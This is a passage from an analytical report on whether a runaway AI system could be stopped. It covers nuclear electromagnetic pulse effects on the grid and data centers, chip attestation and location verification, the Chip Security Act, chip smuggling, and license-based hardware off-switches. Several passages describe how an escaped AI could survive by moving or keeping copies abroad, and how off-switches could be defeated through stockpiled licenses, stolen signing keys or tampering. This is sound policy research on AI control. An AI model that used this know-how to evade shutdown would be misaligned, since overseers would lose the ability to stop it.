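E3 induces far more voltage in a power line than in a server's wiring because the line is much longer. A field of 35 volts per kilometer puts less than a twentieth of a volt across a meter of wiring, but 7,000 volts along a 200-kilometer transmission line. The resulting current can overheat large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, and can make the grid's voltage collapse.

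Cable length matters for E1 too. The EMP Commission, a panel created by Congress, modeled ordinary network cables for its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) and found that a 200-foot cable would pick up about seven times as much current as a 25-foot one. Wires inside a device are short, and a metal case blocks part of the field. A phone running on its battery is therefore much less exposed than an electrical substation, where outdoor control cables can be hundreds of meters long. Optical fiber without metal conducts no current.

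### What happened in 1962

The only direct experience of E1 comes from a few American and Soviet nuclear tests in 1962. The best known is Starfish Prime, which the United States carried out over the Pacific on July 9. Most equipment in Hawaii kept working, but some streetlights went out in Honolulu and burglar alarms rang. Physics Today's *US electricity grid still vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses* also reports damage to a telecommunications relay facility in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometers from the test.

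The Soviet tests are more informative because they took place over land, in Kazakhstan. Savage and colleagues report damage to communications lines, power-line insulators, radar systems and diesel generators. In the most famous case, a surge blew the protective devices along a telephone line about 570 kilometers long. The generator damage is particularly relevant because data centers use diesel generators for backup power.

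Starfish Prime also left a belt of fast electrons around Earth, which damaged or disabled several satellites over the following months, including Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and Telstar 1, which was launched the day after the test. A similar explosion meant to disable computers on the ground would therefore also endanger the satellites of uninvolved countries.

These tests are hard to apply to modern equipment. Equipment in Hawaii in 1962 used vacuum tubes and mechanical relays, which are much harder to damage than microchips. Savage and colleagues think E1 would be a bigger problem today, and they are probably right about society as a whole, since almost everything now depends on electronics. But many modern devices have protection against static electricity, which should help somewhat against E1.

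### The dispute over the grid

According to T&D World, a magazine for electric utilities, unclassified Cold War studies found that E1 could damage unprotected equipment over large areas, but that long blackouts were unlikely because few large transformers would fail.

The EMP Commission was much more pessimistic. Its researchers exposed four industrial control systems, of the kinds that run power plants and pipelines, to simulated pulses, raising the strength in eight steps. All four systems failed in some way, with some needing only a restart and others needing new parts. In separate tests that sent surges through cables, desktop computers were among the easiest items to disrupt or damage.

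The EMP Commission was most worried about relays, which detect faults on the grid and disconnect equipment before it burns out. If E1 disabled enough of them, the grid's collapse and the E3 that followed could destroy transformers that normally take up to a year to replace. The Commission thought the grid in the affected region would almost certainly collapse, perhaps cutting power to 70% of the country or more. Some areas might then have no power for "months to a year or more".

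Restarting the grid would be difficult even if the pulse did little permanent damage. Most large power plants need outside electricity to start their pumps and fans. After an ordinary blackout, that electricity comes from neighboring areas that still have power, but a pulse could black out those areas too.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for utilities, produced much less alarming results. Its three-year study (EPRI 2019) used computer models to calculate the surges that relays might face, then compared them with what relays could withstand in laboratory tests. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* says a moderately strong E1 could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in one of the country's main grids, and a severe one could affect about 15%.

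EPRI also found that E3 could black out several states. But at most 21 of the tens of thousands of large transformers in its model were at risk of overheating after a single explosion. Horton, who led the research, said the findings "do not support the belief" that a pulse could black out the whole country for years.

Three years later, EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) checked the transformer result with more detailed models. It reran the calculation for 11 hypothetical locations, using 89 models of how transformers heat up instead of the original five. It also tried a newer description of the field, using a field strength from the Energy Department.

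| Description of the E3 field | Peak field (volts per km) | Heating models | Transformers at risk, worst location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, original study | 35 | 5 | 21 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, rerun | 35 | 89 | 49 |
| Energy Department, current threats | 25 | 89 | 1 |
| Energy Department, possible future threats | 50 | 89 | 8 |

The increase from 21 to 49 came from a single transformer design. The strongest field put far fewer transformers at risk than the Los Alamos field because it covered a much smaller area. EPRI assumed that the grid would keep operating, which overstates the heating because a collapsed grid stops supplying power to its transformers. EPRI still considered the immediate loss of hundreds of transformers unlikely.

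#### Why the two assessments differ

Part of the disagreement is about the strength of the pulse. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), a critique from a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts, says EPRI's E3 field was 41% as strong as the Commission's, which would put the Commission's at about 85 volts per kilometer. EPRI reran its analysis with a newer field, but took only the field's shape from the Commission and its strength from the Energy Department, so it did not test the critics' worst case.

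The two sides' relay tests also gave different results. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), the longer version of the critique, notes that relays began to malfunction at 3,000 to 5,000 volts in the Commission's tests but failed only at 15,000 volts or more in EPRI's. A malfunction is less serious than a failure, which may explain some of the gap. The Commission calculated that long outdoor cables at substations could carry more than 20,000 volts, so some relays would be at risk under either threshold.

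The main disagreement may be about how losing relays would affect the grid. The Commission argued that suddenly losing even a few percent of them would have grave effects. By that reasoning, EPRI's estimate of 5% to 15% is alarming. EPRI thought E1 was unlikely to cause an immediate blackout across a whole grid, but said it needed more research on how damaged relays would affect the grid's stability.

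Neither side had a good way to settle this. The grid-reliability body NERC told the Commission that no model could be used to predict the outcome of so many simultaneous failures with confidence, so the Commission relied on expert judgment. In 2021 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, described a way to simulate such failures, but said it still had significant work to do before it could draw realistic conclusions about the grid.

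EPRI studied only the transmission system, while the Commission also considered power plants, local power lines, customers' equipment, water, food, telephones and hospitals. EPRI's work is therefore good evidence against the loss of hundreds of transformers, but much weaker evidence that power would return soon.

Estimates of deaths depend heavily on how long the power stays out. The preface to the Commission's report says "many people may ultimately die" for lack of basic necessities but gives no number. Pry, who worked on the Commission's staff, warned Congress of deaths "through starvation, disease, and societal collapse" during a blackout of months or years. EPRI studied equipment and did not estimate deaths. If EPRI is right about transformers and the rest of the system recovers quickly, the toll could be far lower than Pry feared, but nobody has shown that it would be.

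Both sides have a stake in the outcome. EPRI had the support of more than 60 utilities, which would have to pay for much of any new protection, while several people from the Commission have spent years campaigning for that protection. The argument continues in Secure the Grid's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), an advocacy group's report that calls the US grid "completely vulnerable" to the slow currents that E3 and solar storms produce. That claim is hard to reconcile with EPRI's transformer calculations, though a blackout of several states would still be serious.

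### What would happen to the computers

A data center has some protection that a substation lacks. RAND's Vermeer reports that a windowless building with metal siding would cut E1's field to about a tenth of its strength. Masonry and concrete would block less, but still a significant amount. Inside the metal building, the 5,000 volts on a 10-centimeter wire would drop to about 500, which could still damage a chip. The metal cases around the servers would reduce the voltage further.

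In the Commission's tests, once equipment had begun to fail, damage increased roughly tenfold each time the field doubled. Even halving the field should therefore prevent most of the damage. The Commission called this a crude rule of thumb, and it varied between devices, so it can't be used to predict how many servers would survive.

But cables can carry a surge past the walls. A large data center has long power cables, and its cooling plant often stands outside. Its batteries and surge protectors would stop some of the energy, and its longer data links are usually optical fiber, which doesn't conduct a surge. But the Commission found that even a fairly weak simulated pulse substantially damaged ordinary Ethernet equipment. A strong AI model runs on many chips that exchange data constantly, so damage to the network could stop it even if every chip survived. The computers in those tests are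 at least 18 years old by now, so the results are at best a rough guide to how an AI server would fare.

Some machines would only glitch or need a restart, which Savage and colleagues call "upset" to distinguish it from permanent damage. An upset would not stop an AI system for long if its servers restart automatically. Equipment that is switched off is more likely to survive, because a running machine's own power supply can feed a short circuit started by the pulse. A spare server in a storeroom would have a fairly good chance of surviving, as would a disk holding a copy of the weights.

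Many robots and vehicles would probably survive as well. Savage and colleagues doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. Like vehicles, robots have fairly short wiring, so the same may be true of them. In that case, a pulse could leave much of a robot fleet moving while damaging the communications its operators would use to stop it. People would then have to cope with the robots until they needed charging.

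#### The effect of a long blackout

A long blackout could stop many of the machines that survived the pulse. The Commission says emergency generators usually have less than 72 hours of fuel, and their electronic controls might fail before that. Most data centers in the affected area would then lose power within days unless they had their own working power plants or regular fuel deliveries.

But the same blackout would affect hospitals, water systems and telephone networks, which need much more electricity than one copy of an AI model. A server with eight AI chips uses about 15 kilowatts. At the rate of diesel use given earlier for data centers, a generator would burn about 90 liters a day to power it, plus some more for cooling. A large hospital can use a hundred times as much. If fuel ran short, keeping one copy of a model running would be far easier than keeping one hospital open.

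The Commission notes that the blackout caused by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 hampered evacuation by closing gas stations and was a major factor in the failure of police and rescue services. Katrina affected one region, so the rest of the country could send help, but after a pulse over a much larger area, repair crews from elsewhere might be busy at home.

An AI system with copies in other countries would lose only the hardware in the affected area. The people in that area would lose the electricity, communications and computers they need to find the other copies. A pulse would work best against a system that ran in one region, had no backups and depended on the grid. Officials could probably stop that kind of system with less damage by switching off the power to a few buildings.

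### The four things that would have to be true

Vermeer focuses on E1 because it does the most damage to electronics, and treats E3 mainly as a harm to everyone else. He sets out four assumptions that would all have to hold.

A pulse would stop an AI only if it disabled enough of the equipment the AI depends on. Vermeer considers this highly uncertain, especially for large computing sites, whose construction may give them more shielding than ordinary buildings have. He thinks the pulse is more likely to disable the power lines supplying them. That would be a weak result for such an extreme measure, because a utility can disconnect those lines itself.

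A nuclear pulse attack would also require many weapons. One explosion can expose more than a million square kilometers, but Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out because each one changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. An AI system that survived the first detonation might use that time to move.

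EPRI's findings are less reassuring at these numbers than for an ordinary attack, because EPRI modeled one explosion at a time. Multiplying its figure for transformers by 50 would be wrong, since a grid that has already collapsed would not overheat them in the same way. But E1 would hit relays, power plants and telephone exchanges at high strength across the whole country, leaving no unaffected region to help with the recovery.

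Vermeer's third assumption is that the pulse would do more harm to the AI than to humanity's efforts to survive. Backups make this hard to guarantee, because officials would have to know where they were and be confident of destroying them.

#### The risk of nuclear war

The last assumption is that other nuclear powers would not strike back. To reach an AI that had spread around the world, the United States would have to set off nuclear weapons over other countries and cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer says that without prior communication, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and even allies might respond in kind.

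A warning might not help much. Another government would have to believe, within minutes, that the approaching warheads were aimed at an AI system and that no more would follow. The pulse could also damage the radar and communications that government would need to check these claims. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players could not tell for a week whether an AI or a rival country was behind an attack. A government that doubted an AI was responsible would be very unlikely to accept nuclear explosions overhead as a remedy.

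The best reply is that governments could agree to the pulse in advance. But a government willing to let someone set off nuclear weapons above its cities would surely be willing to shut down its own data centers, and a shutdown would do far less damage. A pulse might make sense only if a government had agreed to it but could no longer reach or control the machines on its territory. Even then, the government would have to accept the blackout, and the pulse would also reach neighboring countries.

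The United States could avoid some of this danger by using the weapons only over its own territory. Other countries would still see the launches and might lose satellites. The United States would also have disabled itself while copies of the AI kept running abroad.

The last two of the four assumptions look weakest. Even if better data on shielding showed that a pulse would destroy more servers than he expects, the AI might still have copies elsewhere, and a rival might still attack.

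### Why experiments may never settle it

Nobody can test a modern data center by detonating a nuclear weapon above it. A 1963 treaty bans the United States, Russia and most other countries from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere or in space. A test would also endanger satellites and any power grid within range. Much of what governments know about high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is also classified, because it would reveal details of weapon design and the weaknesses of military equipment.

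Even if a single test were possible, it would leave a lot unanswered, because a data center that survived in one place might fail in another. The result would depend on where the building stood relative to the explosion, which way its cables ran and what they connected to. Savage and colleagues point out that the pulse is stronger but shorter near the center of the affected area, and that it is not always clear whether this does more damage than the weaker, longer pulse farther out.

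Simulators can answer some of the smaller questions. Engineers could expose a rack of AI servers to gradually stronger pulses, send surges through its power and network cables, and measure how much of a radio signal gets through a data center's walls. These tests would at least replace guesses based on old desktop computers, and the results would also help owners protect their sites. In EPRI's tests of relays, shielded cables, surge protectors and similar measures worked against E1 at its assumed peak, and data center owners could install many of the same things.

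However, the Commission's simulator produced a pulse that lasted too long and was too small to hold the long cables that matter most, so the engineers had to use judgment to apply the results to real sites. They could not test how E3 would affect the grid, so they relied on the record of solar storms. The most useful example is a March 1989 storm that blacked out Quebec in less than 90 seconds and left about 6 million people without power for hours. The storm also ruined a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant would have been out of service for about a year if a spare had not been available.

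Vermeer concludes that there is "no practical way" to resolve the uncertainty about what a pulse would do to electronics in real conditions. Officials considering one would therefore have to accept that it would certainly do enormous harm to their own country, without knowing whether it would stop the AI. They could find out only afterward, when many of the instruments and communications needed to check might no longer work.

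## Can a distant party tell what a chip is and where it is?

Some of the newest AI chips can prove their identity over the internet, and the time they take to reply shows roughly where they are. But most of the world's AI hardware is outside any such system, and even knowing exactly what a chip is and where it is reveals very little about what someone is using it for.

Shutting down only the machines that run a dangerous system takes much more information than using a nuclear pulse, which hits everything in range. Officials need to know which chips exist to tell whether they have found them all. They need to know which building the chips are in to cut its power or send someone inside. They also need to know what the chips are running, so they don't shut down nearby machines that may hold a hospital's records.

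### How a chip proves its identity

Remote attestation relies on digital signatures. The chip holds a secret key that it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, designed so that ordinary software can't read it, and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
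2. Each time the chip starts, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the basic software it is loading and keeps a record. Changing one character of the software would give a completely different hash.
3. A distant computer, the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the recorded hashes and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the reply contains its own random number, and compares the hashes with a list of known good values.

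The random number prevents anyone from saving a good reply and sending it again later. The list of good values needs regular maintenance, or a chip with a legitimate software update would fail the check.

A valid reply is strong evidence that a genuine chip took part in the exchange and that it started with approved software. This also makes it hard to pass off one chip as many, which is useful for keeping a register of chips.

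Attestation doesn't show what a computation is for. The basic software can be identical whether the chip is translating recipes or breaking into a bank. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so attestation would probably have shown nothing wrong with the chips.

A designer could also have the chip record a hash of the model's weights, which would help officials find exact copies of a known model. But further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the modified model in Colgan and colleagues' example would show up only as an unfamiliar file, like thousands of harmless ones. An exact copy of an approved model could also be dangerous, depending on its instructions and the passwords it had.

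Researchers with physical access have undermined attestation on commercial hardware, so a reply from a chip that an adversary controls deserves less trust than one from a supervised data center. Identifying a chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key might help. Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs this way with up to 100% accuracy in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, but only in small tests.

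The verifier also learns nothing from a chip that never replies. The chip might be broken, in a warehouse, on a network with no internet connection, or held by a smuggler.

### Finding out what a chip is running

Cloud companies know more about what their chips are and where they are than a distant party can verify from the chips alone. They already record which customer rented which chips, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. The main weakness of such monitoring is that each company sees only its own customers, and nobody sees the chips that an owner runs privately.

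Software can also guess the type of work from patterns in power and network use. According to the same survey, classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers have not systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Recognizing training would also do little to help find an agent that is already trained and running.

The chips themselves could supply better evidence. The H100 already has counters that track calculations and data transfers, but their designers meant them for debugging and did not build them to resist tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that could report how much computing a job used, or which model was running, without exposing the owner's secrets. The paper presents them as a research program with many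 open questions.

For now, officials who wanted to know what a particular chip was running would have to ask its operator and rely on the operator to know the answer and report it honestly.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location checks use *landmark servers*, trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied the method, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

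If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometers. Light travels about two-thirds as fast in optical fiber, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 kilometers. The larger figure is safer because part of the route might use radio, which travels at nearly the full speed of light.

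The real distance is usually well below the limit because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

If the landmark in this example were in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply would rule out mainland China, which is what an export official wants to know. Even Hainan, the island province off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. But the chip could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

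CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even that requires a nearby landmark, because a signal takes only about a third of a millisecond to go 20 miles through fiber and back. A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles. In Northern Virginia it could contain dozens of data centers, so a utility might not know which one to disconnect.

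A shutdown therefore requires the owner to supply the address. A location check can then show whether the address is plausible, and an inspector can visit if it isn't.

#### CSET's comparison

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview CSET published in October 2026, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues had compared five approaches: visiting the chips, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and locating them electronically. They judged each approach on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and delay measurements met all four conditions.

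Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because, as Transformer notes, GPS signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements did. This result depends on the range of assumptions, and it measures only how many smuggled chips were found. Someone planning an emergency shutdown might be willing to pay more for visits, because an inspector can also find the breaker and meet the person who operates it.

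CSET's full September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, concludes that location checks would be affordable and would produce useful leads, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. A certified third party would run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

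### What Nvidia has deployed

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requirement will apply to "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. The software lets these companies prove the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

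Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if each had the computing power of five H100s, they would make up only about 3% to 4% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimated was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Voltgrid News reports that the software's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100.

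Still, the software has made some of the doubts outdated. Barnett and colleagues gave built-in location features their lowest readiness rating in 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster has nothing in writing, but the November requirement makes his account fairly plausible.

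A harder problem is that the wrong person can be using a chip that is in the right place, since a location check can't show who is renting it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on November 16 to deal with foreign customers who get restricted computing power from data centers in third countries. An escaped AI system on rented servers would pose much the same problem, because all the chips it used might be where the owners said they were.

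### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its cosponsors include Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the effort new urgency.

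By July the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). That is a good way for it to become law, since Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year. In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating and expected to release the final text in December.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The department could choose delay measurements or settle for periodic inspections or similar checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, sensibly objects to the word "periodic". If owners can predict an inspection, they can move chips beforehand, so inspections should be random or come at very short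 notice.

The bill has a larger gap as a foundation for an off-switch, because it covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. The two largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, are in the United States, so their chips would be outside it. A chip already in a foreign data center would apparently be covered only if someone moved or transferred it again.

The bill also would not require disabling a chip that fails a check. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a provision that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit where a chip works. This provision probably made the bill easier to pass. The bill would help the government learn where exported chips are and leave the decision about stopping them to a later law.

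### Smuggled and unaccounted chips

Smugglers have already taken many chips out of official view. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs Fleet Intelligence covers. At 32 chips per copy, the smuggled chips could run about 14,000 copies of Kimi K3.

The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the amount smuggled. Researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest, but they don't know what share of all smuggling the known schemes represent. The true total is twice the known amount if that share is half, and ten times the known amount if it is a tenth.

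Smuggling is hard to detect partly because a chip may pass through several companies before it reaches a user, and someone could divert it at each sale. An American company may design a chip that a factory in Asia makes, and the chip may then go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

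A smuggled chip is not necessarily dangerous, and its user presumably knows where it is. But in an emergency, the user would have strong reasons not to tell American officials. Chinese authorities might find the chip more easily, which is another reason to arrange cooperation before a crisis.

Location checks could reduce the number of such chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested in 2024 that regulators use these checks to decide where to investigate and to find missing chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even a check that a skilled smuggler could defeat would give investigators an early sign of trouble. That is a good reason to use imperfect checks against smuggling, though missed chips matter more in an emergency shutdown.

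### Older chips and edge devices

A register could realistically include most new high-end AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that these were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, and that a handful of companies control the supply. TSMC makes most of them. A regulator could therefore collect serial numbers at a few factories without burdening manufacturers that use ordinary chips.

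Older AI chips are harder to include. A software update could add checks to older chips that already have a suitable secret key. But a chip made without one can't later be given an equally trustworthy key, because the manufacturer no longer controls the chip and can't be sure what is receiving the key. Officials could still record the chip's serial number and address, as they would for a machine tool, and inspect it in person from time to time.

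Even new chips would be a problem if they came from other countries. China is unlikely to let an American agency query Huawei's chips, and buyers elsewhere have their own objections to foreign control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a possible incentive: if chips could reliably report their location, the United States would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers might ship them through. That might persuade Malaysia, but it would give China little reason to agree.

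Edge devices are outside these schemes mainly because there are so many of them. Many phones and laptops already contain a security chip that can perform attestation, and companies use it to check the devices their employees bring to work. But owners switch these devices off, lose them, sell them and take them on planes. If a billion devices were registered and 99% replied on a given day, 10 million would not, nearly all for innocent reasons. Investigators couldn't follow up on even a small fraction of them.

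A sensible register would leave out home computers, so officials would have to accept that it could not help them find a weaker AI system running on one.

### A trial of a chip register

A trial could show how complete a register of AI chips can be. It would work best with a single recent type of chip, because the manufacturer knows how many it has made. Cloud companies in several countries would volunteer their chips, and the register would record each chip's serial number, owner, building and emergency contact. Landmark servers would check the chips every day.

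The organizers would then secretly move 200 of the volunteers' chips to other buildings, some nearby and some abroad, and see how many moves the register's staff noticed. If the staff noticed 180, the detection rate would be 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Chips moved only a few miles would probably be the hardest to detect, and they matter more for a shutdown than for export controls.

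The organizers should also call the staff late at night on some occasions, read out a chip's serial number, and ask which building it is in, who could switch it off, and which customer is using it. They would time the answers and send someone to check them. This would quickly show whether the emergency contacts can be reached outside office hours.

Finally, inspectors would visit a random sample of data centers, including some that had not volunteered but agreed to a visit, and record the serial number of every chip of that type. If 930 of the 1,000 chips they found were on the register, the register would be about 93% complete for data centers like those. It would probably be less complete overall, because inspectors can't sample buildings they don't know about and smugglers would refuse visits.

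Factory records would show roughly how many chips the inspectors had missed. Suppose the manufacturer had shipped a million of the chips, and the register, inspections and scrap records together accounted for 900,000. The other 100,000 might be in storage, in use by owners who never registered, or smuggled. A list that complete would be a huge improvement for an export official, but at 32 chips per copy, the missing chips could still run about 3,000 copies of Kimi K3.

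## Can a chip be made to stop on command?

Engineers could probably build an AI chip that stops when its operating license expires, but nobody has yet published a working prototype. In the main proposals, officials would shut down a chip by not renewing its license, so the chip would keep running until the current license expired instead of stopping immediately.

With a good chip register, officials would know which licenses to stop renewing. But the register couldn't stop any chips by itself, because today's AI chips run without a license.

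### Two reports from 2024

The idea took shape in two 2024 reports, one from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip had approved, up-to-date software and a current operating license, and would block the chip if either was missing. CNAS compares the license to a software product key, except that the owner would have to keep renewing it.

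As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, RAND's version combines a license that sets an allowance, a meter that tracks what the chip uses, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could measure time, energy, calculations or data the chip moves to memory.

CNAS argued that much of the technology already existed. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised its data center chips. These commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in a laboratory, but an off-switch might, because the attacker could be the chip's owner.

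Both reports were largely about export controls, where the opponent is a smuggler. A runaway AI system could attack the software around a chip, but it couldn't easily cut the chip open. Protection against physical attack would therefore matter less at first, and the security of the computers that issue licenses would matter more. If those computers renewed licenses automatically, they would keep renewing them for the runaway system until somebody intervened.

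Researchers have since proposed several kinds of switch:

| Design | What stops the chip | Who acts | Can people undo it? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license in firmware | The license runs out | The issuer, by not renewing it | Yes, with a new license | Paper |
| Embedded off-switch | Many small circuits run out of allowance | The issuer, by not renewing it | Yes, unless the issuer loses its signing keys | Paper |
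| Tamper-triggered disabling | Sensors detect tampering | Nobody, because it is automatic | No, if the response destroys the chip | Paper for AI chips; companies sell key-storage devices with similar protection |
| Remote slowing | The license runs out | The issuer, by not renewing it | Yes, with a new license | Paper for AI chips; Nvidia sells a version for virtual graphics cards |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated embedded off-switches, like remote disabling, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

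### Licenses in firmware

The quickest option would change only the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip's hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how it would work:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is for that chip, and checks its records to make sure it hasn't used the license before.
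3. It records the license as used and counts down the allowance as it runs.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it has another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. Owners could request licenses by email and load them by hand, so the scheme would work in a data center with no internet connection.

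This design could cover chips that people already own. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. In 2024, Petrie thought a proof of concept might take only three months and a firmware update might reach existing chips within a year. In December 2025, Nvidia was still saying that its chips had no kill switch. Outsiders can't supply the update themselves, because a chip with these protections accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

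The firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attack, though Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Owners could also simply stockpile licenses. Ten unused one-week licenses would keep a chip running for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could limit this by issuing new licenses only after remote attestation showed that the chip had used its old ones.

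Petrie also argues that chipmakers shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. They could still distribute licenses that a regulator has approved.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

A year later, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed scattering thousands of small security circuits across each AI chip, which would make the off-switch much harder to remove. Each circuit would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its addition or data routing, and would block that part until a valid license arrived.

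Every circuit would have its own allowance, which would start at zero when the chip powered on, go up with each valid license and go down with each operation. A circuit with no allowance left would stop working, and the chip could no longer compute properly.

Petrie chose expiring permission over a stop message because a message can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Using thousands of circuits also makes the chip harder to attack. An attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here they would have to get past thousands of circuits without damaging the chip, and then do the same on the next chip.

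The circuits would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need less than 0.5% of the number in an H100, which has 80 billion.

But a design that is hard to defeat may be easier to trigger by accident. If each of the 10,000 circuits had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would have at least one failed circuit that year, or roughly 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Petrie expects designers to control this risk as they do for a chip's other circuits, which is reasonable, since a modern chip already needs billions of transistors to work.

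A mistake in the design would be more serious, because it could stop every chip of the same model at about the same time. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of security circuit so that an attacker who defeats one kind still has to defeat the others. But each added kind makes the chip less reliable, because a fault in any one of them could stop a lawful owner's chip.

Issuing the licenses would also be a big job. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licenses per circuit per day. The issuer would then have to produce 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

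#### How it could fail

Petrie separates failures of the chip from failures of the system that licenses it. The chip could fail because of flaws in the license check, physical tampering, theft of stored secrets, sabotage during design or manufacture, or weaknesses in the cryptography. Outside the chip, someone could steal or destroy the signing keys, or the network could fail.

A thief with the signing keys could license any chip, so the switch would no longer stop anything. Destroying the keys or cutting the network, however, would eventually stop chips that should be running.

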